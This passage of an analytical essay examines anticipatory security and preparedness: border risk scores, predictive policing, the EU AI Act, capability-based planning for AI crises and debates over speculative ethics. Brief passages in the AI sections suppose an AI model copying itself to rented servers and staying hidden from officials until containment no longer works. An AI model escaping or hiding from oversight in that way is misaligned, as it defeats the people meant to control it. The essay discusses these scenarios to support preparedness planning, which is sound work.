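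Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence can work without perfect information, and that an unrestrained race would be more dangerous. This is reasonable when applied to making a threat, since a good chance of sabotage may be enough to make a rival hold back. It is less reassuring when applied to carrying out the threat, because a mistake could start a war between nuclear powers.

Inspections would help with this more than stronger threats. If inspectors cut the share of ordinary projects flagged by mistake from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, about 83 per cent of flagged projects would be real bids. But inspections depend on cooperation, and Iran stopped cooperating at its bombed sites after the strikes. A government that sabotaged a rival's AI project could lose its ability to monitor the next one.

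## Judging people by what they might do

Border officers cannot search passengers for their intentions, so after the attacks of September 2001, governments tried to infer them from the records passengers leave behind, such as bookings and card payments. In *The Politics of Possibility* (2013), the geographer Louise Amoore argues that this changed how security officials reason. They had mostly relied on how often something had happened before, but now they also use fragments of data to infer what kind of person might exist and what that person might do, however improbable the act. Some of the methods came from business. For example, designers of software for catching casino and insurance cheats found new customers in homeland security.

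### One traveller's score

Amoore's main example is e-Borders, a British programme that used travel data to give people entering or leaving the country a risk score or flag. She describes its rules in *Data derivatives* (2011), an article that became a chapter of the book. Under one of her sample rules, a passenger who pays cash for a ticket, flies to London on a certain route and orders a certain meal is searched, though none of these facts is suspicious by itself. The border officer sees a flag on a screen and doesn't need to know what produced it.

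Amoore calls the flag a "data derivative". Just as traders can use a financial derivative to bet on the price of an asset without owning it, officials can act on a flag, or pass it on, without keeping the records behind it. The flag concerns "what can be imagined and inferred about who we might be". She therefore thinks privacy rules that limit which records a state may collect miss part of the problem. Canada's privacy commissioner had meal choices removed from passenger data because they could reveal a traveller's culture, but software can still draw inferences from the remaining data.

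Much of the system was human guesswork. Software designers and mathematicians wrote the rules in what they called a "rapid fire Q & A" with police, customs, immigration and counterterrorism officers. They asked each other what age range to set for drug couriers on a route, or whether to connect a seating pattern with a one-way ticket. An e-Borders official described a customs officer who could read through pages of sea journeys and recognise that an odd trip, made in several stages and paid for in cash, was just a contract seaman going home. The programme was meant "to automate that kind of intuition". After the London bombings of July 2005, Prime Minister Tony Blair asked for its trial to cover flights from Pakistan, and British citizens of Pakistani origin became a category of interest. Officers who see only the flag can't tell whether the rule behind it was drawn from thousands of cases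 or suggested by somebody in a meeting.

The designers did correct their rules. One rule flagged passengers with a one-way ticket that someone else had bought less than five days before the flight. It kept flagging people on ski routes, because insurers buy such tickets to bring injured skiers home, so the designers added flight routes to the rule. They changed it because it was picking out the wrong people, which is what most of us mean by an error, although Amoore argues that false alarms are never errors within such a system, since they only help to refine it. More seriously, the designers could correct only the false alarms they could explain. They could identify the injured skiers because they turned up in groups, but a man whose uncle paid for a hurried flight to a funeral would look like any other flagged passenger.

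### Whether the score goes beyond probability

An obvious objection to the subtitle of Amoore's book, *Risk and Security Beyond Probability*, is that the software computes statistical associations. The e-Borders team itself discussed whether a risk score above 50 per cent was a useful indicator at a given time of day. Even a sympathetic review, Security Praxis' *Private consultancies, risky individuals and low-probability-high-consequences scenarios*, calls the calculations "actuarial". The blog It's Her Factory adds that hunches also draw on the past, because what looks out of place to a programmer depends on what the programmer is used to seeing.

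Amoore can reply that she never denied the use of statistics, and that the change is in how officials use them. In a later article, she writes that "even the least probable elements can be incorporated and acted upon". An insurer drops a factor that doesn't predict claims, but a security designer may keep such a factor because an attacker could conceivably fit it.

Each side is right about half of the calculation. The combination of cash, meal and route is evidence of an attacker only if it is more common among attackers than among other travellers. Officials can use millions of bookings to estimate its frequency among other travellers, which might be one in 10,000. If one attacker in 100 also fits it, a flag makes an attack about 100 times as likely as before. If only one attacker in 10,000 does, a flag doesn't change the probability. But there have been too few attackers to count, so officials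 have to imagine how they would travel. The system therefore uses frequencies for ordinary passengers and possibilities for attackers. "Beyond probability" fairly describes how officials make up for the missing data, but whether the flag works still depends on the unknown frequency among attackers.

### One hundred attackers among 100 million travellers

Even an excellent test produces mostly false alarms when the events it looks for are very rare. Suppose 100 million people travel in a year and 100 of them are attackers. A test that catches 99 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 other travellers.

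| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 99 | 1 |
| Other travellers | About 100,000 | About 99.9 million |

Only about one flagged person in 1,000 is an attacker. For half of the flagged people to be attackers, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent traveller in a million. Amoore quotes the common reassurance that 99.9 per cent of people are travelling in a perfectly normal manner. Among 100 million travellers, the remaining 0.1 per cent is 100,000 people, and nearly all of them are harmless too.

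The test is still informative, because a flagged traveller has a one in 1,000 chance of being an attacker, compared with one in a million for travellers in general. This could justify a second look at a passport, but hardly a detention. Questioning each flagged person for ten minutes would take nearly 17,000 hours. A second test of the same quality would leave 98 attackers and about 100 others, provided its mistakes were independent of the first test's. But a test that used the same booking data would probably flag many of the same innocent people again. The assumed 99 per cent is also generous, because nobody has a hundred real attackers to try the test on.

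Real screening does better than this because it also looks for more common crimes and checks names against police databases. But the European Court of Justice noted in a 2022 ruling on airline passenger data that staff checks had shown at least five in six of the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 to be false matches. Amoore adds that looking for unknown threats can distract officials from known ones. After a man tried to blow up a flight to Detroit on 25 December 2009, critics complained that nobody had connected the details in his travel data, although his name was already on a watchlist.

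### When officials supply the bomb

Police who suspect someone of a future crime can watch and wait, or they can run a sting that offers the suspect a chance to commit it. Hong and Szpunar (2019), in *The futures of anticipatory reason*, examine these stings in American counterterrorism. They describe the future as an "epistemic black market", where officials can get claims accepted that would not normally pass as knowledge. For example, nobody can check the claim that a man would have bombed a building someday, but the sting produces an event that seems to confirm it. They argue that this loose standard of truth often serves to reinforce and extend familiar kinds of state control.

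The case of James Cromitie shows how much officials can contribute to a plot. An FBI informant offered him $250,000 and provided fake bombs, which Cromitie and three other men took to synagogues in New York in May 2009. The judge said that only the government could have made a terrorist out of him, but the law required her to sentence him to at least 25 years. She ordered his early release in January 2024.

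In American law, an entrapment defense fails if the defendant was already disposed to commit the crime. Gantar, in the *Hastings Constitutional Law Quarterly*, uses Cromitie's case and another to argue that courts have made this disposition easier to prove in terrorism trials. Prosecutors have relied heavily on constitutionally protected material, so a jury may have to infer from a defendant's opinions what he would have done.

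RANE's *Using Sting Operations Against Jihadists* (2015) defends stings on the grounds that a would-be attacker meets an informant instead of a real terrorist who could train and equip him, and that others may avoid contacting militants for fear of a trap. The philosopher Seumas Miller, in *Use of stings in counter-terrorism*, accepts stings only if they work, no less intrusive method is available, and the target already intends a serious crime and could reasonably be expected to resist the inducement.

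Miller says that police create a crime when, without them, the target would lack the predisposition, ability or opportunity to commit that type of crime. Many sting targets have no bomb and don't know how to get one, so ability is the hardest part of this test for the FBI to meet. RANE answers that a real terrorist could have supplied the bomb later, which is itself a claim about a possible future.

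How much a sting reveals about a suspect's intentions depends on the offer. If only a committed attacker would accept it, acceptance is strong evidence that the suspect intended an attack. An offer of $250,000 might tempt a poor man with little interest in terrorism, so his acceptance shows much less. Police could learn more by offering no money and giving the suspect several easy chances to withdraw.

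### Lists of people

Shootings are much more common than terrorist attacks, so police have enough past cases to test predictions about them. In 2013 Chicago's police used records of people arrested together to list 426 residents whom their model rated as about 500 times more likely than average to become homicide victims. *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the record of a National Academies expert workshop, reports that three of the city's 405 homicide victims over the next year were on the list. In a city of about 2.7 million people, those listed were still killed at nearly 50 times the average rate, but the list missed more than 99 per cent of the victims.

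Police in Chicago misused their Strategic Subjects List. Although the list mainly predicted victims, many people took it for a list of criminals, and officers had little guidance on how to use it. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, found that people on the list were no less likely to become victims than a comparison group, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

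Later models predicted much better. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022), Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues used police records on almost 644,000 people in Chicago. Of the 500 people their model placed at highest risk, almost 17 per cent were shot within 18 months, 106 times the city's average. They calculated that it would be worth spending up to $190,900 on each of the 500 if doing so halved their risk, or a little over $2 million for each shooting prevented.

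But 83 per cent of the group did not become victims. This matters little if the prediction leads to an offer of help, which may benefit even a man who was never going to be shot, but a great deal if it leads to repeated police stops. Heller and colleagues recommend social services, and see legal and ethical barriers to using the predictions to target law enforcement.

Los Angeles used a cruder method in a programme called LASER. A person received five points each for a violent crime, gang membership, a handgun arrest, and being on parole or probation, plus one point for every contact with the police. Officers sought out and stopped the people with the highest scores, which raised their scores further. A gang member on parole started with 10 points, and six stops raised his score to 16, above the 15 points of someone with three five-point factors and no stops. The programme ended in 2019,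 after an audit found no strong evidence that it had reduced crime.

Police made predictions about people long before they had software, and their predictions may be less accurate than an algorithm's. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe and George Kikuchi of the Philadelphia police compared an algorithm with officers and police analysts, and found that the algorithm was significantly better at identifying the people most likely to cause serious harm. This is a good reason to prefer the algorithm when police have to choose whom to watch, but it isn't evidence that watching people reduces crime.

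### Maps of places

Most predictive policing concerns places, and mistakes about places usually do individuals less harm than mistakes about people. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from a program formerly called PredPol, with crimes reported to the police. Fewer than 100 matched. One reason was that the program made about 80 predictions a day in a town that never reported more than 22 crimes in one day, so most of them had to be wrong. Many victims also never report crimes, so some predictions that didn't match may have been right. The low success rate can't show whether officers would have guessed any better. Plainfield's police said they had hardly used the program, and they gave it up.

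A better test is whether crime falls. In a Philadelphia experiment that Ratcliffe described in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), researchers randomly assigned areas to different police responses. Property crime fell by 31 per cent where a marked car patrolled the predicted area, but this amounted to only three crimes over three months. Violent crime did not change. Youngsub Lee and colleagues reviewed 161 studies in *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (2024), but only six provided strong evidence, and their results ranged from no effect to a moderate one. Ratcliffe replies to critics that "the comparison point is not no policing", since a sergeant's hunches about where to send officers are biased too. He is right about the comparison, but most of the 161 studies did not make it, because they only tested how well a model fitted past crimes.

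### The European Union's ban

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality assessment. The reasoning is that the state should judge people by what they have done. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban is much narrower than commonly believed.

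| Use of AI | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Predicting a person's crimes from a profile alone | Banned |
| Supporting a human assessment that rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime | Allowed as "high-risk", with special duties from December 2027 |
| Predicting where crime will occur, without profiling individuals | Outside the ban |
| Use exclusively for national security | Outside the Act |

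The scope of the ban depends on the word "solely". The European Commission's non-binding guidelines say that any additional evidence must be real, substantial and meaningful, so an officer merely approving a score should not be enough to avoid the ban. But outsiders can't easily tell whether an officer has thought about a score or just accepted it. Dutch probation staff used a program called OxRec about 44,000 times a year until an investigation found that it misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases, which would be about 11,000 a year.

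The ban might not protect Amoore's traveller. A government could treat her score as a matter of national security, which the Act does not cover, although a system it also used for ordinary policing would have to comply. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules people have written. A rule about cash, meals and routes that officers wrote themselves could therefore escape the ban, while a similar rule learned from data might not.

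In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, leaving the ban on crime prediction in place. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems in law enforcement and border control from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a police force that adds a genuine human assessment can use a crime-prediction system without having to prove its accuracy under the Act, although data protection and discrimination laws already apply. By June 2026, according to Forkast, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities meant to enforce the Act.

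## Preparedness for emergencies of any kind

Preparedness starts from the assumption that some attacks, floods and epidemics will happen despite efforts to prevent them, so planners ask what has to keep working when they do. A hospital generator doesn't make storms, hacking or bombings less likely, but it lets staff treat patients through a power cut caused by any of them, and managers can buy it without predicting which will happen. A risk score, by contrast, helps officials stop an attack only if it identifies the right person in time.

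### From enemy targets to vital systems

Much of this way of planning grew out of the study of bombing. Before the Second World War, American air strategists studied which parts of an enemy's economy to destroy so that the rest would stop working. After the war, analysts asked why German factories had kept producing weapons under heavy attack, and found that Germany had spare capacity and could substitute other materials for scarce ones. Andrew Lakoff, who wrote a history of this planning with the anthropologist Stephen Collier, described these origins to Nucho in *Succeeding through Failure*. During the Cold War, American planners asked the same questions about their own economy.

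Collier and Lakoff (2008) explain in *Distributed preparedness* that early civil defence planners mapped the country as a set of likely targets, then fitted their plans to the existing structure of states and cities to limit federal intervention in local life. Hydrogen bombs made local rescue and repair look inadequate. By 1956, according to Collier and Lakoff in *System Vulnerability and the Problem of National Survival*, officials had records of about 20,000 factories and the 400 largest power stations on computer tape. They could estimate which of these an attack would destroy, but not how much the surviving factories would produce, because each depended on suppliers that might be gone.

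Walmer Strope, a naval analyst, gave Congress the example of a dry dock that could withstand a blast of 50 pounds per square inch but drew its power from a plant that could withstand only five. The dock's extra strength was useless without power, so the next dollar should go to strengthening the plant.

Collier and Lakoff (2015), in *Vital Systems Security*, trace these techniques from nuclear planning to natural disasters, pandemics and infrastructure failures. The American government merged civil defence and disaster relief in 1979, when President Carter created the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA adopted "all-hazards planning", which treats earthquakes, floods and enemy attacks together because they all require early warning, cooperation between agencies, public information and recovery.

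The merger left open which hazards deserved most attention. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Lakoff noted that Democratic presidents had tended to emphasise natural disasters, while Republican presidents had tended to emphasise civil defence. Interest in civil defence has recently revived. *Civil Defense in the 21st Century* (CNA, 2026) examines the need for a renewed American approach, and the British government has added a Home Defence Programme to its all-hazards planning.

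### The Civil Contingencies Act 2004

Britain also moved from planning for war to planning for emergencies in general. Its existing law was the Civil Defence Act of 1948, as Castle Point Council's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* explains. Severe floods and fuel-price protests in 2000, followed by foot-and-mouth disease in 2001, led ministers to review that law, according to the Civil Contingencies Secretariat's official guide, *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*.

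The UK Parliament's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* (2004) defines an emergency mainly by the damage it threatens. Loss of life, homelessness, and disruption to supplies of money, food, water or energy all count, whatever the cause, though the Act also names war and terrorism. Councils, emergency services and some other public bodies must assess the risks and keep plans for continuing their own work and for dealing with the emergency, including by preventing it where they can. The Act therefore separates preparedness from prevention less sharply than Anderson's table does.

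*The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (Contingency Planning) Regulations 2005* (UK Government, 2005) allow one plan to cover several kinds of emergency. Every plan must provide for training and exercises and make clear who decides whether an emergency has begun. The officials in RAND's European AI exercises lost time arguing about who should make that decision.

British emergency planning still uses probability. Ministers can issue assessments of how likely an emergency is, and local planners must adopt them. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) explains that departments rate the likelihood of each national risk over the next two to five years and also describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of that risk. In its response to the Covid-19 inquiry, the UK Government (2025) described a "risk agnostic" framework that forms the basis for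 plans against particular risks. Officials therefore use probabilities to help choose which dangers to study, but much of their preparation doesn't depend on how likely each danger is.

Collier and Lakoff argue that protecting vital systems lets governments handle emergencies as a normal part of constitutional government, without extraordinary executive powers. The first part of the British Act supports their argument, since it consists of routine duties to assess, plan and practise. The second part, however, lets ministers make temporary regulations with the force of an Act of Parliament. Ministers didn't use that part against Covid-19, but they closed businesses and confined people to their homes under other laws. Even if preparedness doesn't require such powers, governments can still be tempted to use them.

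### From unlike scenarios to one list

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials chose 15 disaster scenarios, including an anthrax attack, an influenza pandemic, a nuclear explosion and a major hurricane. They used the scenarios to list critical tasks that they could assign to particular agencies.

A regional planner can do the same on a small scale. She writes four scenarios that have little in common, goes through each hour by hour or week by week, and lists the tasks it would require. She then combines the tasks that recur.

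| Capability | River flood | Pandemic | Cyberattack on the power grid | Chemical plant explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning the public | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Finding people who cannot cope alone | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Backup power for hospitals | Needed | | Needed | |
| Protective masks for staff | | Needed | | Needed |
| Rescue boats | Needed | | | |

The planner also has to set a standard for each capability, usually based on the hardest scenario. A warning about a pandemic can take a day, but a warning about a chemical cloud has to reach people within minutes, so she sets the standard for warnings at minutes. Finally, she checks which agency could meet the standard today and pays to close the gaps.

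The planner can do much of this without ranking the disasters by probability. Every flood that requires boats also requires warnings, so the region can never need boats more often than warnings, however likely floods are. If the warning system costs no more than the boats and does at least as much good each time it is needed, she should buy it first. But she cannot use this reasoning to choose between masks and backup power, because they are for different disasters. She needs at least a rough idea of which disaster is more likely, or enough money to buy both.

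The choice of scenarios can also implicitly rank threats. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that 12 of the 15 American scenarios involved terrorism. If planners score equipment by the number of scenarios in which it is useful, equipment useful only against terrorists could score 12 and equipment useful only in a hurricane could score one, although hurricanes strike the United States almost every year.

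### Covid-19 and the country that ranked first

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and Britain came second. Covid-19 began to spread within months, and both countries had high death rates.

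Early studies suggested that the index was a poor guide to what happened. In 2020 Enoch Abbey and colleagues found that it did not predict how well members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were responding. Tess Aitken and colleagues found that countries with higher scores had more reported cases and deaths.

Raw death counts are a poor test, however, because high-scoring countries tend to have older populations and better records. Suppose the disease kills 3 per cent of infected people over 65 and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. If 20 per cent of one country's people are over 65 and 4 per cent of another's, the first will have about three times as many deaths per infection, even with equally good treatment. If the second country also records only a third of its deaths, the first will appear to have more than nine times as many.

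In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both problems by using estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, and adjusting for age. They found that countries with higher scores had generally lost fewer people. Some of the team had helped produce the index and so had an interest in the result, but their corrections were reasonable. The question remains unsettled, because a 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, which also adjusted for age and estimated unreported infections, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. It did find fewer infections in countries where people trusted their government and one another.

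The adjusted studies measured different things. Ledesma's team compared deaths across whole populations, while the *Lancet* team looked separately at catching the disease and dying of it. The evidence is therefore mixed on how much preparedness helped on average, but a high score clearly did not guarantee a good result. Age cannot explain the American record, because the United States has a younger population than Japan and most of western Europe, yet had a higher death rate than most rich countries. The index mainly measured whether a country had laboratories, plans and trained staff, and could not show whether its leaders would use them well.

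British planners' problem was instead their focus on influenza, which also limited Exercise Cygnus. Mengesha and colleagues note that the planners did not anticipate how easily people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. The Cabinet Office says its planning now covers all five routes by which diseases spread. This is a better use of the all-hazards method than the earlier plan, which had a general name but prepared for only one disease.

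### Systems and people

Critics argue that preparedness protects systems before people. Lakoff argued this in his SSRC essay, after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. He wrote that planners asked about evacuation routes, hospital capacity and the electrical grid, but did not treat poverty or a lack of health insurance as signs of how ready a city was. Many New Orleans residents had no car, so an evacuation that relied on driving was bound to leave many of them behind.

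Lakoff sees the same priorities in the response to Covid-19. Governments defined "essential workers" by the infrastructure they kept running, and "flattening the curve" was meant to spread cases out so they did not overwhelm hospitals, not necessarily to reduce the total. The Global Health Security Index did include some social conditions. It ranked the United States 175th for access to health care, but high scores in other categories still put the country first overall.

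Lakoff also told Nucho that preparedness "succeeds even when it fails". After a disaster, officials ask for more exercises and better warning systems, and seldom ask whether inequality or distrust caused more of the damage. Massumi makes a similar complaint about preemption, and the remedy is the same. Officials can state beforehand what a measure should achieve, such as how many patients a hospital will be able to treat during a week without mains power.

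Defenders can reply that people depend on the systems. A patient on a ventilator at home may be the first to suffer when the power fails. British planning also includes direct help. Anderson describes rest centres and emergency medical centres meant to care for everyone regardless of legal status, alongside backup communication systems for businesses. By 2026 the Cabinet Office described vulnerable people as the core of its plan and noted that someone may be vulnerable in a long power cut but not in another emergency.

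This answers the charge that planners ignore people, but not that they notice hardship only when it becomes part of an emergency. By the planners' own method, access to a doctor and a safe home both belong on a list of measures that are useful in many futures, because they would help people in pandemics, heatwaves and floods. Planners who leave them off probably do so because their list covers only what emergency agencies do. Lakoff himself does not reject preparedness. He thinks tools such as vulnerability assessment may help with climate change, though nobody yet knows whether they will be enough.

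### Planning for AI emergencies

In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues proposed applying the scenario method to AI. They argue that governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, and that this works badly when experts' estimates of AI risks differ by orders of magnitude. They think it is easier to work out what a government would have to do in a given scenario. For example, if an unreleased AI model copied itself to rented computers, someone would need to detect the copy, take charge, and have the legal power to make the cloud company shut it down.

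They first build a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing the stories they find most vivid, they describe each class by three yes-or-no features. For biological threats, these are whether someone intends the harm, whether the user has authority to use the AI for that purpose, and whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread. The three features give eight combinations, and they look for a scenario to fit each. When several fit, they choose the most severe.

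Next, the team lists 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. For each scenario, raters ask whether the capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score how effective it would be and how much it would harm others. They write down their reasons before scoring.

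In the last step, a government chooses a decision rule and applies it to the table of ratings. It can use a "no-regret" rule to pick capabilities that help in many scenarios without severe side effects. Alternatively, it can count only capabilities that could change the course of the crisis, or consider only the scenarios that threaten human existence.

The team tested the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities and rated each no more than twice, so the results are illustrative:

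- Raters thought governments would need to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, compared with 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyberattacks.
- Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most decision rules.
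- Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once.
- Four capabilities mattered only in the existential scenarios, and all four were ways of containing AI, its computing power or the infrastructure it runs on.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could start work before agreeing on its attitude to risk, because most rules ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since most of the rules count capabilities that raters judged at least partly effective and differ mainly in the conditions they add. When only capabilities with a decisive effect counted, mobilising institutions dropped to 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing AI systems in use rose to 32 per cent, the highest figure. A government that wants to be organised may therefore spend differently from one that wants to be able to stop the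 crisis.

The finding about loss of control is more worrying, if it holds up, because one weak part can make a strong response fail, as with Strope's dry dock. If a government has a 90 per cent chance of having each of the 12 capabilities ready, independently of the others, it has only about a 28 per cent chance of having all 12 ready.

The team's cheapest recommendations are also its most convincing. It wants governments to decide now which institution would lead in each kind of AI crisis, and to check their working relationships with AI companies and allies. Both steps would help in many scenarios and cost little if no crisis comes. But the method offers no way to decide when to make the more expensive investments.

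### Responses tied to a threshold

An if-then commitment specifies when to act. Holden Karnofsky, a researcher on AI risk, set out the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer promises to take specified measures, such as strengthening security or delaying release, if tests show that its model has a specified dangerous ability. Nobody has to predict when the ability will appear. The safeguards against biological misuse that Anthropic and OpenAI activated in 2025 followed this pattern, except that the companies acted when they could not rule the ability out.

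Such a commitment depends on a reliable test and on the developer's willingness to follow through. Mengesha and colleagues report that developers' thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Competition also weakens these commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy so that any slowdown would depend on rivals taking measures that Anthropic could verify.

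Capability-based planning avoids arguments about thresholds at the start, because a government can appoint a lead institution or train investigators without first measuring what any model can do. The government will still need some trigger for using drastic powers, such as ordering a data centre to shut down, so the two approaches fit together well. Officials can use a threshold to decide when to act, but they also need the ability to respond. California's incident reports, for example, will achieve little if the officials who receive them cannot investigate or contain the incidents.

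### Resilience and the disaster nobody survives

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that estimates of extinction risk can guide policy. They make a broader case for preparedness in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They want governments' AI policy to focus mainly on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They recommend measures such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government and stronger cyber defences.

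They prefer this to "nonproliferation", their term for keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands. They think such restrictions would be hard to enforce as equally capable AI becomes cheaper to build. Restrictions could also make society more fragile, because a flaw in one of a few dominant models would affect nearly everyone. Some defences also work better outside the model. A request for an AI system to write a persuasive email often looks the same whether it comes from a salesman or a thief, but an email provider can check for suspicious links and senders.

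Resilience also helps with slower harms that experts struggle to predict. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Exposure Scores* that researchers asked three newer AI models to apply a well-known method for rating how exposed jobs are to AI. The average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models. The paper urges policymakers to move from prediction to preparedness. Support for people who lose their jobs would be useful whichever rating proved right.

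The capacity to recover from emergencies does not help when an event makes recovery impossible. Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that people cannot deal with existential risks by trial and error for this reason. If an AI system permanently took control from humanity, for example, excellent hospitals and incident reports would not help a country recover.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such a sudden loss of control is unlikely, because people adopt new technology slowly and institutions have time to adjust. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI is already speeding up research, which is some reason to doubt this, although faster research does not necessarily mean faster adoption. Either way, Narayanan and Kapoor's answer addresses only how likely the event is, not whether resilience would work if it occurred.

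Preparedness can still help if the disaster develops in stages. In 2020 Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg described three layers of defence against extinction: preventing a catastrophe from starting, responding before it becomes global, and ensuring that some people survive if it does. If each layer independently had a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 0.1 per cent. If survival were impossible once the catastrophe became global, the chance of extinction would rise to 1 per cent, because only the first two layers could prevent it.

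The containment measures in Mengesha and colleagues' pilot belong mostly to the second layer. They could stop a dangerous AI system if officials detected it in time to cut off its computing power. They would not work against a system that stayed hidden until it no longer needed that computing power. In that case, a government has to rely on prevention, including some of the restrictions that Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid.

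## The dispute over speculating about new technologies

Preventing a disaster from a new technology often means thinking about machines that nobody has built yet. Philosophers call moral argument about such machines "speculative ethics", usually as a criticism. Critics say it treats guesses as forecasts and neglects technologies already in use. Its defenders reply that once a technology exists, it may be too late to change it.

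### From "if" to "then"

The best-known criticism came out of a debate about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Enthusiasts expected it to lead to brain implants, factories that assemble goods molecule by molecule, and even immortality. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to arguments of the form "if such a thing were possible, then we must act now."

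One of his examples is life extension. If people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. That is a reasonable thing to say about an imaginary treatment. But the argument easily turns into the claim that anyone who questions the research today is complicit in murder, which makes sense only if the research is likely to succeed. Nordmann's case against such arguments has five steps:

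1. Speculative ethicists move from "if people could do X, problem Y would arise" to "we must deal with Y now".
2. This move is sound only if there is good reason to expect X within a relevant period.
3. There is no such reason in the case of radical human enhancement, which depends on breakthroughs that nobody has made.
4. Ethical attention is scarce, so work on Y takes time away from technologies that already affect people.
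5. Ethicists should therefore study present technologies and research programmes instead.

The second step requires more than mere possibility. Nordmann distinguishes what the laws of nature allow from what people can actually build, and complains that enthusiasts treat them as the same. He contrasts their visions with global warming, where people first checked that the trend was real and did not have to assume any new invention.

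Enthusiasts often supply the missing reason by extending a trend. Nordmann quotes the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words through brain signals. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006, and according to the minutes they might match natural speech by 2020. That date depends almost entirely on how one extends the trend. Speech runs at roughly 750 letters a minute, 150 times the devices' speed in 2006. They would reach it by about 2013 if their speed kept multiplying by 20 every four years, but not until the twenty-seventh century if it kept rising by 38 bits a minute every four years.

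In 2023 a team led by the neurosurgeon Edward Chang reported an implant that turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. The workshop's guess was therefore too optimistic, but not absurd. Nordmann could fairly answer that the implant decodes attempted mouth movements rather than thoughts, and that decoding thoughts was the step he doubted most.

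Nordmann's scepticism about artificial intelligence has held up less well. Nick Bostrom had written in 2006 that picturing 2050 without human-level AI meant making a big assumption, so people should also consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann accused him of treating an uncertain event as an equally likely one, and called the prospect "incredible". Nordmann was right that failing to rule something out does not make it as likely as not, but Bostrom needed to claim only that it was likely enough to think about. In October 2026, with 30 of those 50 years left, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that mathematicians had been unable to solve since 1991.

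Nordmann also argues that it is paternalistic to judge a future society by today's values, because new technologies change the people who live with them. This is a fair objection to condemning memory implants, which later generations might take for granted, but a weak reply to warnings of mass death, which people are unlikely ever to find acceptable.

His advice on what ethicists should study is better than his forecasts. While ethicists debated mind-reading machines, doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation, which can change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. He also lets critics examine any vision used to justify current research, however remote its goal. Superintelligence is such a vision, because leading AI companies say they are trying to build it.

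### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that ethicists should concentrate on what is most valuable rather than worry about speculation. In her view, this can mean studying an improbable event if enough depends on it. She argued that a rule against speculative cases would leave scientists without ethical guidance and exclude some of the most important work in ethics. Similarly, she argued that a version of the precautionary principle that considers only "credible" threats can be less cautious than ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

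Roache's reply weighs probabilities by stakes, so anyone can abuse it by inventing a large enough disaster, as in Pascal's mugging. It also leaves out timing. Suppose an ethics council has time to study either a brain stimulator that 10,000 patients already use or an imagined implant that has a 2 per cent chance of reaching 10 million people. The implant would affect more people in expectation (200,000). But if the council could give equally useful advice about the implant in ten years, when it will know whether the implant works, it should help the existing patients first.

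Other writers accept speculation but limit its uses. The philosopher Armin Grunwald thinks it has a place in exploring ideas about future technology but does not count as applied ethics. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* similarly finds unrealistic cases easier to justify in basic moral theory than in practical advice. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School goes further, arguing that idealised technologies can yield only theoretical knowledge and no practical recommendations. That is too strict, because someone who knows very little about a future technology can still sensibly recommend paying a few people to watch for signs of it.

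### The Collingridge dilemma

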